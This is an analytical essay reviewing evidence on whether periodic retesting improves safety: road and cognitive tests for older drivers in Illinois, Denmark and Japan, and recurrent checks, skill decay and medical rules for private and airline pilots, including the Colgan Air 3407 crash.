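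The change could serve as a natural experiment, cleaner in one respect than the 1980s trials because it removed the knowledge test but kept the eye test. Researchers could compare the crash records of drivers over 70 before and after October 2024, using drivers in their late sixties to account for other changes on the roads. They would also have to account for the no-fail online course that older drivers could previously take instead of the test.

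## Retesting older drivers in Illinois, other US states, Denmark and Japan

California's researchers mostly left drivers over 70 out of their trials, although the few they included did no worse without renewal tests. In most places, extra checks apply to older drivers. In 2014, Tefft counted 19 states that made drivers renew more often after a certain age and 15 that barred only older drivers from renewing by mail or online. Denmark, Japan, Taiwan and the Canadian province of Ontario added a cognitive test, a short check of memory and thinking.

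Dementia, poor eyesight and slow reactions become more common with age, so a test should find more unsafe drivers among 80-year-olds than among 40-year-olds, and wrongly fail fewer safe drivers for each unsafe one it catches. But older drivers look dangerous by some measures and safe by others.

### Crashes per driver, per mile and per resident

Measured by crashes per licensed driver, older people look safe. The Illinois Secretary of State (2023), which issues the state's driver's licenses, reported 24.39 crashes per 1,000 license holders aged 75 and over in 2022, a lower rate than for any age group from 16 to 69.

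The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Illinois mandatory on-road driving test for older drivers* (2016) includes insurance figures for four Midwestern states that don't road-test older drivers. In those states, cars whose main driver was 75 to 80 had about 13% more collision claims a year than similar cars whose main driver was 55 to 74. The difference was 26% for drivers aged 81 to 86 and 35% for those 87 and older.

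Older people look worst per mile, because they drive so few miles. Plotted against age, deaths per mile form a U, with high rates among the youngest and oldest drivers. Siren and Meng (2010), in *Helbredsmæssig kontrol ved ældre bilisters kørekortsfornyelse*, a Danish evaluation of health checks at license renewal, give two reasons to distrust this curve:

- Older people are frail. The same impact is about three times as likely to kill a 70-year-old as a 20-year-old. Frailty may account for 60% to 95% of older drivers' excess risk of dying in a crash.
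- People who drive little have more crashes per mile at any age, partly because they spend more of their time at city junctions and less on motorways. Studies in several countries compared older and middle-aged drivers who covered the same distance each year, and found no extra risk among the older ones.

These averages can hide a small group of dangerous drivers. Siren and Meng cite estimates that drivers with dementia have 2.5 to 3 times the normal risk of an accident.

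The choice of measure matters even more in judging a retest, because the retest changes how many people drive. Suppose a county has 10,000 residents over 80, and 5,000 of them drive and have 120 crashes a year between them. A new test leads 1,000 of these drivers to stop driving. The table shows the results if those 1,000 were typical drivers, unusually safe ones or unusually dangerous ones.

| Invented example | Before the test | Typical drivers stop | Safe drivers stop | Dangerous drivers stop |
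| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Crashes a year | 120 | 96 | 112 | 60 |
| Crashes per 1,000 residents | 12 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 6 |
| Crashes per 1,000 drivers | 24 | 24 | 28 | 15 |

Crashes per resident fall in all three cases because fewer people drive. Only the crash rate per driver shows whether the riskier drivers were the ones who stopped, but most studies of older drivers count crashes per resident. Tefft did so because many states had no reliable historical records of license holders by age.

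Rates per license holder can also mislead. Where renewal is easy, people who no longer drive may keep a license as an identity card, which makes the average license holder look safer.

### The Illinois road test

By 1986, Illinois was road-testing drivers from age 69. In 1989 it raised the starting age to 75 but shortened the renewal period from four years to two for drivers from age 81, and to one from age 87. According to Siren and Meng, Rock studied these changes in 1998 and found no effect on safety from either dropping the test for drivers aged 69 to 74 or testing drivers over 81 more often.

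Two other states once had similar tests, but Indiana repealed its test in 2005 and New Hampshire in 2011.

The most favorable evidence for the Illinois test comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that analyzes insurance data. Its researchers used claims from 2011 to 2014, when the test still started at age 75. They compared older drivers with drivers aged 55 to 74 within each state, then checked whether the gap in Illinois differed from the gap in Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Wisconsin. This method controls for anything that affects all of a state's drivers equally, such as bad winters.

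| Illinois compared with four neighboring states | Ages 75–80 | Ages 81–86 | Ages 87+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodily injury claims per insured car | 8% lower | 12% lower | 4% lower (not significant) |
| Collision claims per insured car | 1% lower (not significant) | 4% lower | 5% lower |
| Insured cars, relative to drivers aged 55–74 | 11% fewer | 18% fewer | 27% fewer |

Bodily injury claims cover injuries to people outside the at-fault driver's car. Claims for injuries inside the car showed no clear pattern and were significantly lower only at ages 81 to 86.

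The largest differences are in the last row. Together, the first and last rows imply that Illinois had about 18%, 28% and 30% fewer bodily injury claims in the three age groups than if it had resembled its neighbors. The smaller number of insured cars alone would have reduced claims by 11%, 18% and 27%. So most of the apparent benefit, and nearly all of it at 87 and over, came from fewer older people driving.

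The same figures give a rough idea of who stopped driving. If the Illinois rules changed who drove but not how well they drove, the missing drivers aged 81 to 86 would have had about 20% more collision claims than average for their age, and about 55% more bodily injury claims. Those aged 87 and over would have had only 10% to 15% more claims of either kind. The rules may have removed somewhat riskier drivers in their early eighties, but at the oldest ages they seem to have removed people almost regardless of risk.

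The effects also varied by place. Illinois had 44% fewer insured cars with drivers aged 87 and over in urban counties, and 16% fewer in less built-up counties. The institute suggests that people with no bus or train have more reason to take and pass the test. Outside the cities, bodily injury claims per car did not differ significantly from those in neighboring states at any age, although the estimate for the oldest drivers was 9% higher.

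This study has two serious weaknesses. The researchers could not separate the effect of the road test from that of the short renewal periods, since no other state required annual renewal from age 87. They also had no data from before the rules existed. An 85-year-old can manage without a car more easily in Chicago than in most of Iowa. The researchers adjusted for the number of vehicles per square mile in each county but not for public transport, so older people in Illinois might have owned fewer cars even without a road test.

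Other studies are less encouraging. The institute also examined New Hampshire's test and found it ineffective, according to *Road Tests for Old People May Not Improve Safety* (24/7 Wall St., 2017). A 2013 federal study, summarized by the institute, found that older drivers in Illinois had fewer crashes per resident but more per licensed driver. This looks like the case in the invented example where safe drivers stop driving. It could also mean that people who hardly drove gave up their licenses instead of taking a road test, so the remaining license holders drove more on average. That would fit the lower claims per insured car.

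### Raising the age to 79, and then to 87

In January 2022, Illinois raised the starting age for the test from 75 to 79 as an emergency measure. Licensing offices had closed for two and a half months during the pandemic, renewals had piled up, and officials wanted fewer older people in waiting rooms. The legislature extended the change that December and asked the Secretary of State's office to study whether it endangered the public.

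In its 2023 report, the Illinois Secretary of State's office found no significant increase in crashes per licensed driver and recommended keeping the new age. Among drivers aged 75 and over, fatal crashes rose from 97 in 2021 to 110 in 2022, but the number of license holders rose too, so the rate stayed at 0.17 per 1,000. The rate for all crashes barely changed.

This comparison could hardly have shown an increase in crashes. The change exempted only the 279,333 drivers aged 75 to 78, but the office looked at everyone aged 75 and over, a group of roughly 650,000 judging by its crash rates. Drivers aged 75 to 78 renew every four years, so only about 70,000 of them would have been due for a test in 2022. Because their renewals were spread over the year, people who had skipped a test made up only about 5% of the whole group on average. If skipping it had made them crash 20% more often, the group's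 crash rate would have risen by about 1%, or a quarter of a crash per 1,000 drivers.

The office also had no control group, such as older drivers in Indiana or Wisconsin. It compared 2022 only with earlier years, two of which the pandemic had disrupted. The fatal crash rate had ranged from 0.14 to 0.19 over the previous four years, so only a large change would have been noticeable.

The exemption could also have led to more crashes without raising the rate per license holder, if it encouraged people to keep driving who would otherwise have quit. The number of older license holders was growing anyway, because the first baby boomers turned 75 in 2021, and the report doesn't separate this growth from any caused by the exemption.

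The 2023 report adds very little to the other evidence, which does not show that the exemption did harm. The 1989 change, which ended testing for people aged 69 to 74, had no visible effect, and the insurance study found only a 1% difference in collision claims at ages 75 to 80.

The legislature then went further than the office had recommended, passing a law in 2025 that raised the starting age for the driving test to 87 (Schweikert, 2026, *New Illinois driving test age requirements start July 1*). Drivers aged 79 to 86 still take the eye test, and the renewal periods stay the same. The law also gives close relatives a way to report a driver whose health or thinking has declined.

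The new exemption is hard to reconcile with the insurance data. Drivers aged 81 to 86 were the only group with significantly lower claims under all four types of coverage, yet the state has stopped testing them. It still tests drivers aged 87 and over, among whom the rules reduced driving the most and seem to have been least effective at singling out risky drivers. A legislator could argue that the oldest drivers have the most claims per car, and that the two-year renewals, rather than the tests, may have produced the benefit at 81 to 86.

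Researchers can now study that second possibility by separating the effect of the road test from that of more frequent renewals for the first time. In July 2026, Illinois dropped the road test for drivers aged 81 to 86 but kept their two-year renewals. If claims in this group rise relative to those in neighboring states over the next few years, the road test was probably preventing some claims.

### Appearing at the licensing office

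Some evidence suggests that requiring older drivers to renew their licenses in person matters more than the tests they take when they do. Tefft examined fatal crashes in 46 states from 1986 to 2011. For each age group, he estimated how the rate of involvement in fatal crashes changed when a state changed its renewal rules. He divided this by the change among drivers aged 40 to 54 over the same period, to account for safer cars, new speed limits and other changes that affected drivers of all ages.

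Tefft found that drivers aged 85 and over had 31% fewer fatal crash involvements per resident when states required them to renew in person. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 52% fewer, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. He found no significant effect in the six younger groups, aged 55 to 84, so the one significant result could be due to chance. Grabowski and colleagues had found the same pattern at 85 and over in 2004, but they probably used some of the same crashes.

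An eye test made no further difference when drivers already had to renew in person. In states that allowed renewal by mail or online, however, requiring an eye test was associated with 36% fewer fatal crash involvements among drivers aged 85 and over. Requiring older drivers to visit an eye doctor therefore had about the same benefit as requiring them to visit a licensing clerk.

Tefft found no effect from written tests or road tests, but he warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. Only four states required written tests during the period and only three required road tests, so he had few rule changes to study. For drivers over 75, the evidence on road tests comes almost entirely from Indiana's repeal, because Illinois made no change at those ages and New Hampshire dropped its test five months before the data end.

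He suggests that an office visit might save lives partly because staff may notice that someone is confused or can barely walk, and send that person for a full assessment. In Missouri, licensing staff made 27% of the referrals for medical review, usually for reasons like these rather than poor eyesight.

Alternatively, the visit may discourage people from renewing. In 2004, Florida began requiring an eye test from drivers aged 80 and over who renewed by mail or online. Of those eligible to renew, 20% never tried, though some of them would have stopped driving anyway. Of those who did try, 93% succeeded, so about 6% of all eligible drivers tried and failed. Fatal crashes among drivers aged 80 and over fell by 17%, with no similar fall in two neighboring states.

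Hamann and colleagues, who include Tefft, looked at more recent and less severe crashes. Their data cover 19 million drivers aged 40 and over who crashed in 13 states between 2000 and 2019. They report two main signs that looser rules did harm:

- Drivers aged 65 to 74 had 8% more crashes per resident in states that required in-person renewal less often than every other time than in states that required it every time (rate ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.16).
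- Drivers aged 75 and over had 18% more injuries per resident after states lengthened the time between visits (rate ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.39). This estimate comes from five states that changed their rules, and allows five years for the change to take effect.

The 8% figure is weak evidence. In the same comparison, drivers aged 40 to 54 had 15% more crashes in the states with looser rules, and drivers aged 55 to 64 had 16% more. Those estimates are less certain, but renewal visits are unlikely to matter more to a 45-year-old than to a 70-year-old, so those states probably had more crashes for other reasons. In an analysis limited to states that had changed their rules, the figure for ages 65 to 74 shrank to 2%, and it fell below zero when the analysis allowed for a five-year delay.

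The injury result is more convincing because drivers under 75 in the same five states showed no similar increase. But it is one of 30 estimates in the paper's two main tables, and one or two of those would look significant by chance. All six estimates for drivers aged 75 and over point toward harm from looser rules, though most are small and they draw on overlapping data. In-person renewal may well reduce deaths and injuries among the oldest drivers, but neither study shows whether it does so by identifying unsafe drivers.

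### Denmark's cognitive test

Denmark used to require drivers to renew their licenses at 70, 74, 76, 78 and 80, and then every year, each time with a doctor's certificate. In May 2006 it added a cognitive test to the doctor's examination. The test combined questions from a common dementia questionnaire with a clock-drawing exercise.

Officials had first tried the test in one county, South Jutland, among about 6,000 people renewing their licenses. The share refused renewal rose from 0.6% to 1.5%, and fewer people than usual applied. The researchers who ran the trial concluded that the test could improve road safety, but they had not looked at crashes.

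In a 2012 journal article, Siren and Meng compared the 32 months before the national change with the 32 months after it.

| Denmark | Sept 2003–Apr 2006 | May 2006–Dec 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers aged 18–69 in fatal crashes | 702 | 753 |
| Drivers aged 70+ in fatal crashes | 72 | 82 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders aged 18–69 killed | 195 | 213 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders aged 70+ killed | 81 | 112 |

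The number of older drivers in fatal crashes did not fall, and deaths among older pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders rose by 38%. Siren and Meng think the test led some older people to give up their cars and travel in more dangerous ways.

That explanation is plausible, but the numbers are too small to confirm it or rule it out. The driver figures are consistent with anything from about 20% fewer fatal crashes to 50% more, so the test could have had a worthwhile benefit that the study did not detect.

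The rise in deaths outside cars is also less certain than Siren and Meng's calculation suggests. They put the probability of such a rise occurring by chance at less than one in a thousand, but they treated the 81 deaths in the first period as a fixed benchmark, even though that number was also subject to chance. Allowing for chance in both periods gives a probability of about 4%. Deaths among younger pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders also rose, by 9%, and the difference between the two age groups' increases is not statistically significant.

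An older comparison of Finland and Sweden is consistent with the Danish findings. Finland required a medical certificate from drivers at 70, while Sweden required nothing. Hakamies-Blomqvist and colleagues found in 1996 that Finland had no fewer crashes among older drivers than Sweden, but more casualties among older people outside cars. The two countries differ in other ways, so Siren and Meng preferred to study one country before and after a change.

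Siren and Meng also make an argument that does not depend on crash data. They imagine a perfect test that identifies all of the roughly 8,000 Danish drivers with severe dementia and no one else, and assume that these drivers have three times the normal risk of death or serious injury. About one in 500 of them would be killed or seriously injured in a year. Taking away all 8,000 licenses would prevent about 15 such accidents a year, and for each one prevented, 499 people who would not have had one would also lose their licenses.

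The argument is a good corrective, but the ratio is based on a single year. Over five years, the same 8,000 people would have about 80 such accidents, or one for every 100 licenses. The calculation also leaves out other people these drivers might injure.

Denmark ended age-based renewal in 2017. According to *Afskaffelse af lægetjek for ældre bilister skaber udfordringer for demente og pårørende*, from the Danish research center VIVE, most older people drive less or stop by themselves when they notice that their driving has got worse. People with dementia may not notice, so someone else has to persuade them, and without a compulsory check that tends to be their families. VIVE considers this a bigger problem than crashes, because few people with dementia keep driving.

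### Japan's two versions of the test

Japan introduced a cognitive test in June 2009 for drivers aged 75 and over, who renew every three years. At first, people whose results suggested dementia could still renew, and had to see a doctor only if they later committed certain traffic violations. Since March 2017, they have had to see a doctor before renewing, and those diagnosed with dementia lose their licenses.

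*Increased traffic injuries among older unprotected road users*, by Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara, cites earlier work which found that the 2009 version did not reduce crashes among older drivers. Their own study covers injuries to pedestrians and cyclists from 2005 to 2016. They criticize the Danish study as a simple before-and-after comparison, and use people aged 70 to 74, who did not have to take the test, as a control group. Relative to this group, injuries rose among women aged 75 to 84 in the three years after the test began, and rose only later among men over 80 and women over 85.

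The control group may explain part of this. Injury rates were falling at all ages, and among women they seemed to fall fastest at 70 to 74. If women in their early seventies were becoming safer for some unrelated reason, older women would look worse by comparison. The increase among men is also hard to attribute to the test, since the increase started only after every older driver had taken the test once or surrendered their license. Ichikawa and colleagues had no data on how much people walked or cycled, and they acknowledge that a shift from driving to walking and cycling is speculation.

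The stricter 2017 rule gives the best evidence that cognitive screening reduces crashes. Inada, Tomio and colleagues (2023), in *Association between mandatory cognitive testing for license renewal and motor vehicle collisions*, again used people aged 70 to 74 as controls, with data from July 2012 to December 2019. From March 2017 to the end of the study, they estimate that the change led to:

- 3,670 fewer collisions among drivers aged 75 and over (95% confidence interval 2,104 to 5,125 fewer)
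- 959 more injuries among pedestrians and cyclists of the same age (95% confidence interval 24 to 1,834 more)

The fall in collisions is statistically clear but small. Drivers aged 70 and over had about 603,000 collisions in the seven and a half years of the study. At that average rate, they would have had almost 230,000 in the 34 months after the change, and the reduction was less than 2% of that number. It occurred only among men.

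The increase in injuries is less certain, since the interval almost reaches zero. If both estimates are right, Japan had about one extra injury to an older pedestrian or cyclist for every four collisions it avoided. A collision and an injury aren't equivalent, because a collision can hurt several people or hurt one only slightly, and injuries on foot are more serious. Among people aged 80 to 84, Ichikawa and colleagues' figures show that about 9% of injured pedestrians died within a day, compared with about 3% each of injured drivers and cyclists. Whether the policy saved lives overall therefore depends partly on whether former drivers mostly walk or cycle, which neither study measured.

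Critics of the Japanese test often say that many dangerous drivers pass it. In 2018, about half of the drivers over 75 who caused fatal accidents had shown no sign of decline on the test, according to *Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration*, a study of how people react when they press the wrong pedal. This shows that the test can't prevent most of those crashes, but not that it fails to identify risky people. If three quarters of all older drivers showed no decline, for example, the remaining quarter would be causing half of the fatal accidents, at three times the rate of the others.

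### Who stopped driving

Researchers disagree about what the Japanese results mean. Inada and colleagues concluded that screening older drivers and encouraging them to surrender their licenses may prevent collisions. Anu Siren, who led the Danish study, told The Hospitalist that Inada's team had not shown that any drop in collisions occurred "because 'unfit' drivers were removed from the road," since the team had counted collisions per resident.

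The Japanese researchers partly agree. In the University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety—but at a Cost*, Masao Ichikawa, the study's senior author, attributes the fall in collisions to men surrendering their licenses or driving less. He calls the policy "something of a two-edged sword" and recommends aiming it only at drivers likely to crash soon. Both sides agree that many people stopped driving without failing a test, and that some of them probably got hurt while walking or cycling. They differ mainly on whether those people were dangerous drivers.

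There is some evidence that many were not. Siren and Meng cite several studies in which people who gave up their licenses under age-based rules were typically women, often healthy and still able to drive. Ichikawa and colleagues mention a Japanese survey in which older women were more afraid of driving than men and expected to stop earlier. This could explain why the 2009 test seemed to affect women first, and why women's collisions did not fall after 2017.

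The Illinois insurance data, however, suggest that the people who stopped driving there were at least slightly riskier than those who continued. People who doubt their own driving sometimes have good reason to, and a test could be useful if it prompts them to act on that doubt. The evidence fits a mixture of the two, in proportions that probably vary by country, sex and age.

Stopping the wrong people from driving can cause harm beyond road injuries. Studies have linked giving up driving to depression, worse general health and fewer activities outside the home. These studies may exaggerate the harm, because illness is often the reason people stop driving, but losing a car must be hard for someone who lives far from shops and friends. Siren and Haustein reviewed the research in *Driving licences and medical screening in old age* and found no evidence that the benefits of age-based screening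 outweigh its disadvantages. Siren is an author of much of the research critical of screening, so this judgment is not fully independent, but the Japanese study is the only one here that found a clear fall in crashes after a government introduced a cognitive test.

Matthew Rizzo, a neurologist who led the American Academy of Neurology's 2010 guidelines on dementia and driving, also doubts that age should trigger retesting. He told The Hospitalist that age has weak and erratic effects on driving, while declines in thinking and eyesight have large ones. The guidelines advise doctors to assess people who have a diagnosis and discourage screening everyone above a certain age. But some people with dementia have no diagnosis, and a compulsory check might be the only time anyone looks for it.

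Better records could settle much of the dispute. A licensing agency could compare the past crashes and violations of people who let their licenses lapse at a retest with those of people the same age who renewed. If the two groups had similar records, the retest mostly discouraged drivers who were no riskier than those who renewed. Siren and Meng could not make this comparison in Denmark because the police register held only valid licenses, so drivers who gave theirs up disappeared from the data.

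## Pilots: certificates that last and checks that recur

A US pilot certificate is a license with no expiry date. It stays valid unless the holder surrenders it or the government suspends or revokes it, under the rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Duration of Pilot and Instructor Certificates and Privileges*. To fly, the pilot must also have completed certain checks recently. If one lapses, the pilot keeps the certificate but can't use some or all of its privileges until the check is done. Most drivers, by contrast, have a license that expires but don't have to take a driving test to renew it.

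The checks differ greatly between people who fly for pleasure and people who fly for airlines.

### What a private pilot has to do

Suppose a 45-year-old accountant flies a four-seat Cessna at weekends. She needs a flight review every 24 months. The federal regulation *§ 61.56 Flight review* requires at least one hour on the ground and one hour in the air with an instructor. The review must cover the current operating rules, but the instructor chooses the maneuvers, which might include steep turns, slow flight, recovery from a stall, a simulated engine failure and a few landings.

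If the instructor is satisfied, he signs her logbook. If he isn't, he records the flight as a lesson, not a failure, and she can practice and try again or find another instructor. He doesn't report it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying. She can skip the review if, in the past 24 months, she has passed a flight test for a new certificate or rating or completed a phase of an FAA-sponsored proficiency program.

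The eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* also requires her to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days before she can carry passengers. She can do them alone in an afternoon, and nobody grades them. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years can therefore legally fly three circuits of the airport alone and then pick up a passenger.

She also needs a medical qualification, traditionally a third-class medical certificate from an FAA-approved doctor. The certificate lasts five years for pilots under 40 and two years for pilots 40 and older, according to *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022).

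Enforcement depends largely on pilots' honesty. Shackelford's *Flight Review Requirements Under FAR §61.56*, an article from a law firm, notes that inspectors usually discover a missed review only when they read the pilot's logbook after an accident, incident or violation.

### What an airline captain has to do

The accountant's neighbor, also 45, is an airline captain. The rule in LegalFix's *§ 121.441* requires him to have a proficiency check every 12 months in the type of aircraft he flies, and either another check or an approved simulator course every six months. A traditional check starts with questions about the aircraft's systems and moves to a simulator. There the captain may have to abandon a takeoff, continue another after an engine fails, recover from an approaching stall, and fly an instrument approach and landing with a failed engine.

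The grader is an FAA inspector or a check pilot, typically an FAA-approved senior pilot at the same airline. If the captain flies a maneuver badly, the check pilot may stop, give some training and let him repeat it in the same session. If he still falls short, the airline can't let him fly passengers until he passes a check.

Once a year he also takes a line check, in which a check pilot watches him command a flight over a typical part of the airline's routes, as CustomsMobile's *§ 121.440* sets out. The check can reveal habits a pilot might hide in a simulator, such as rushing a checklist. He needs three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft every 90 days, though the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* lets him do them in an approved simulator. From age 40 he needs a new first-class medical certificate every six months.

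Many large airlines use an alternative called the Advanced Qualification Program. The airline analyzes what its pilots need to do, then designs its own cycle of training and tests for the FAA to approve. Crews fly a whole simulated trip on which something goes wrong, as well as a list of maneuvers, and the evaluator grades both their teamwork and how they handle the aircraft. The airline sends the FAA anonymous results, which can show whether many pilots struggle with the same thing.

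### How quickly private pilots lose their skills

The best evidence on private pilots comes from *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983), an FAA study that retested people on the same tasks over two years. It started with 42 FAA employees, mostly engineers and technicians, who had just earned their certificates. At each retest, they flew a Cessna 172 with the same check pilot and performed 29 tasks, which took about three hours in total. He marked each measure, such as airspeed or heading, as within tolerance or not.

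The pilots got about 9% of the measures wrong at certification, 38% after 16 months, and 42% after 24 months. The table gives results for some of the tasks.

| Measures flown correctly | At certification | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks before takeoff, with a checklist | 100% | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Engine failure in flight | 92% | 88% | 67% | 77% |
| Landing at an airport without a control tower | 94% | 68% | 55% | 51% |
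| Flying at the lowest controllable speed | 83% | 62% | 37% | 39% |
| Steep turns | 79% | 54% | 51% | 38% |

Many of the errors were in thinking and procedure. On the last check, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, and 70% set up at least one stall exercise incorrectly.

A review every 24 months can find lost skills and help restore them, but a pilot who rarely flies will be rusty for most of the time between reviews. Seven pilots who had no further training saw their error rate rise by 27 percentage points in the first eight months, which was most of their eventual loss. Eleven others had about 40 hours of instrument training during that time for a different project, and their error rate rose by only 6 points. It rose by about another 21 points in the following eight months, after most of that training had ended.

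These figures exaggerate the problem for active pilots. By the last check, the average participant had gone more than five months without flying. Only 21 of the original 42 participants remained. An airspeed slightly outside the tolerance also isn't necessarily dangerous.

The pilots were also poor judges of what they had forgotten. Before the eight-month check, their predictions of how well they would fly overall had a correlation of 0.50 with their actual performance, where 1 is a perfect match. For individual tasks, the average correlation was only 0.36. This is a problem for the flight review, which leaves pilots to decide what to practice between reviews.

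A written test would not have filled the gap. Scores fell from 91.5% to 82.2% over the first eight months, but they were only weakly correlated with errors in the air (r = −0.29). The correlation wasn't statistically significant, although a study of only about 30 pilots could easily miss a moderate link.

Slow flight is one of the skills that faded most, and one of the more dangerous to lose. A wing that moves too slowly stalls, or stops producing enough lift, and a pilot near the ground may have no room to recover. General Aviation News (2026) reports that accidents related to slow flight are three to four times more likely to be fatal than others. The 90-day rule doesn't require any slow-flight practice beyond what a normal landing involves.

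### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots fly often, but computers do much of the flying. To find out how this affected pilots' skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away one automated system after another. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the previous year.

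The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, with the autopilot and its on-screen guidance switched off, they strayed off course in only one of 48 assignments. They missed an assigned speed in seven, compared with four when everything was automated. Only two of the pilots said they ever practiced flying without these aids.

They did much worse when they had to keep track of where they were. When they navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

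The researchers then disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. All but one pilot followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of them triggered it at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, which is correct, but only five added power.

Casner and colleagues didn't test these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing a strange failure. But all were working airline pilots, so they had presumably passed their regular checks. Those who said they sometimes practiced puzzling instrument failures in recurrent training did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that this training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. With only 16 pilots,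 the study would have missed a modest benefit, but the explanation is plausible because a test that pilots can predict mostly maintains the skills it covers.

### Why airline flying is safer

Airline flying is far safer than private flying. Mills and Greenhaw (2021), in *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, estimated that pilots with third-class medical certificates had 7.0 accidents per 100,000 flight hours between May 2017 and the end of 2019, of which 1.4 were fatal. From 2017 to 2019, US airlines had three fatal accidents in more than 50 million flight hours, or at most 0.006 per 100,000, which is less than 1/200 of those pilots' fatal accident rate.

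Later figures are similar. General aviation, which covers private, business and instructional flying, has recently had slightly under one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. The airline rate remains far lower, though a single disaster can greatly increase the number of deaths, as in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

Airline flights have many other safety advantages over private ones, so it would be wrong to credit most of the gap to recurrent checks. An airliner has two pilots, at least two engines and equipment that warns of nearby terrain and traffic, and it has to meet stricter design standards than a small private plane. A dispatcher on the ground helps plan the flight and shares responsibility for it with the captain. Professional mechanics follow an approved maintenance program. Airliners also use long runways, whereas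 a private pilot may land on a short grass strip with no control tower.

The 747 pilots in the simulator study also got more practice, flying about 20 times as many hours a year as the median third-class pilot, who flew about 30. Even without checks, they would be less likely to lose their landing skills.

Mills and Greenhaw left out pilots who held the first- and second-class medical certificates used for commercial flying, because these pilots log many hours at work but have most of their accidents on personal flights. These careful, well-tested pilots seem to be much safer at work than on their own time, which suggests that the setting matters a great deal. This doesn't prove that checks are useless, since a check in a Boeing may do little for someone's skill in a Cessna.

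Nobody has measured how many crashes the checks on airline pilots prevent. Regulators have apparently never run a trial like California's on pilots, and passengers would probably not agree to one. The case for the checks rests on evidence that skills fade and on the number of people one mistake can kill.

### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its speed fell too low. The control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The captain pulled back on it, which raised the nose and slowed the aircraft further. It stalled and hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

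The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, blamed the captain's response to the warning. He had failed three flight tests for certificates and ratings before Colgan hired him in 2005, and he failed two more checks at the airline. Each time he retrained and passed, which made him legally as qualified as a pilot who had passed everything on the first attempt.

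The tests had repeatedly found a weakness, but nobody put the results together. The captain told Colgan about only one of his three earlier failures. The law then required airlines to ask an applicant's previous employers for records, but they needed the applicant's consent to see records of failed FAA tests, and Colgan didn't ask for it. The airline knew about the two failures on its own checks, but it had no formal program for pilots who kept having trouble, and the NTSB found that its electronic training records were not detailed enough to show the pattern.

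The checks also left out unexpected stalls. In standard stall training, pilots knew the warning was coming and practiced recovering with as little loss of height as possible. The captain had also never practiced in a simulator with the device that automatically pushes the nose down when a stall is imminent, and on the night of the crash he pulled against it. The FAA has since required airlines to train pilots in full stalls.

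The captain's failed tests were a good reason to give him more training and watch him more closely. They are easy to interpret after the crash, but they didn't show beforehand that he was going to crash. Other pilots have failed several tests and gone on to fly safely for decades, and an airline that dismissed everyone with two failures would lose many of these safe pilots.

Congress responded in 2010 by ordering the FAA to build a database of pilots' records. Under the final rule, published in 2021, airlines must look up an applicant's record, including failed FAA tests, before letting them fly. They must also report their own pilots' training and check results, disciplinary actions and dismissals. In September 2024, the database fully replaced the old system, in which employers requested records from each other.

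The NTSB listed the FAA's slowness in setting up the database among the contributing causes of a February 2019 crash, in which an Atlas Air cargo jet dived into a bay near Houston, killing all three people on board. The first officer had reacted wrongly to an accidental change in the autopilot's mode. He had struggled in training at several previous airlines and had hidden some of this from Atlas.

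The database solves the problem of sharing results, but each airline still decides what to do about them. It may also give check pilots a reason to be lenient, because they know a failure will follow a colleague for the rest of his career.

Other reforms followed the Colgan crash, so nobody can say how much the database adds. Congress required new airline first officers to have much more flight experience, normally 1,500 hours, although both Colgan pilots already had more than that. The crew had chatted during the descent, when they should have discussed only the flight. The FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020) rule requires airlines to train captains in leadership and mentoring.

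### BasicMed: relaxing the medical check

In May 2017 the United States relaxed medical certification for many private pilots under a program called BasicMed. The change is a rare chance to see what happens when an aviation regulator loosens a recurring check, but it provides no evidence about flight reviews, which these pilots still need.

A BasicMed pilot sees any state-licensed physician every four years and takes a medical education course every two, instead of going to an FAA-approved examiner. Among other conditions, the pilot must have held an FAA medical certificate at some time after July 15, 2006, according to ISHN's *Congress, FAA ease medical requirements for GA pilots*. The original rules limited these pilots to small aircraft at moderate speeds and altitudes and did not let them fly for pay. General Aviation News (2023) reported that nearly 80,000 pilots had qualified by March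 2023.

Mills and Greenhaw compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with 95,305 pilots who held third-class certificates.

| May 2017 to December 2019 | BasicMed | Third-class certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median age | 67 | 57 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.6 | 1.4 |

After adjustment for age, flight hours and other factors, the odds of an accident were 9% higher for BasicMed pilots, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% lower to 30% higher. In accidents with a completed investigation, the NTSB never named an existing medical condition as a cause.

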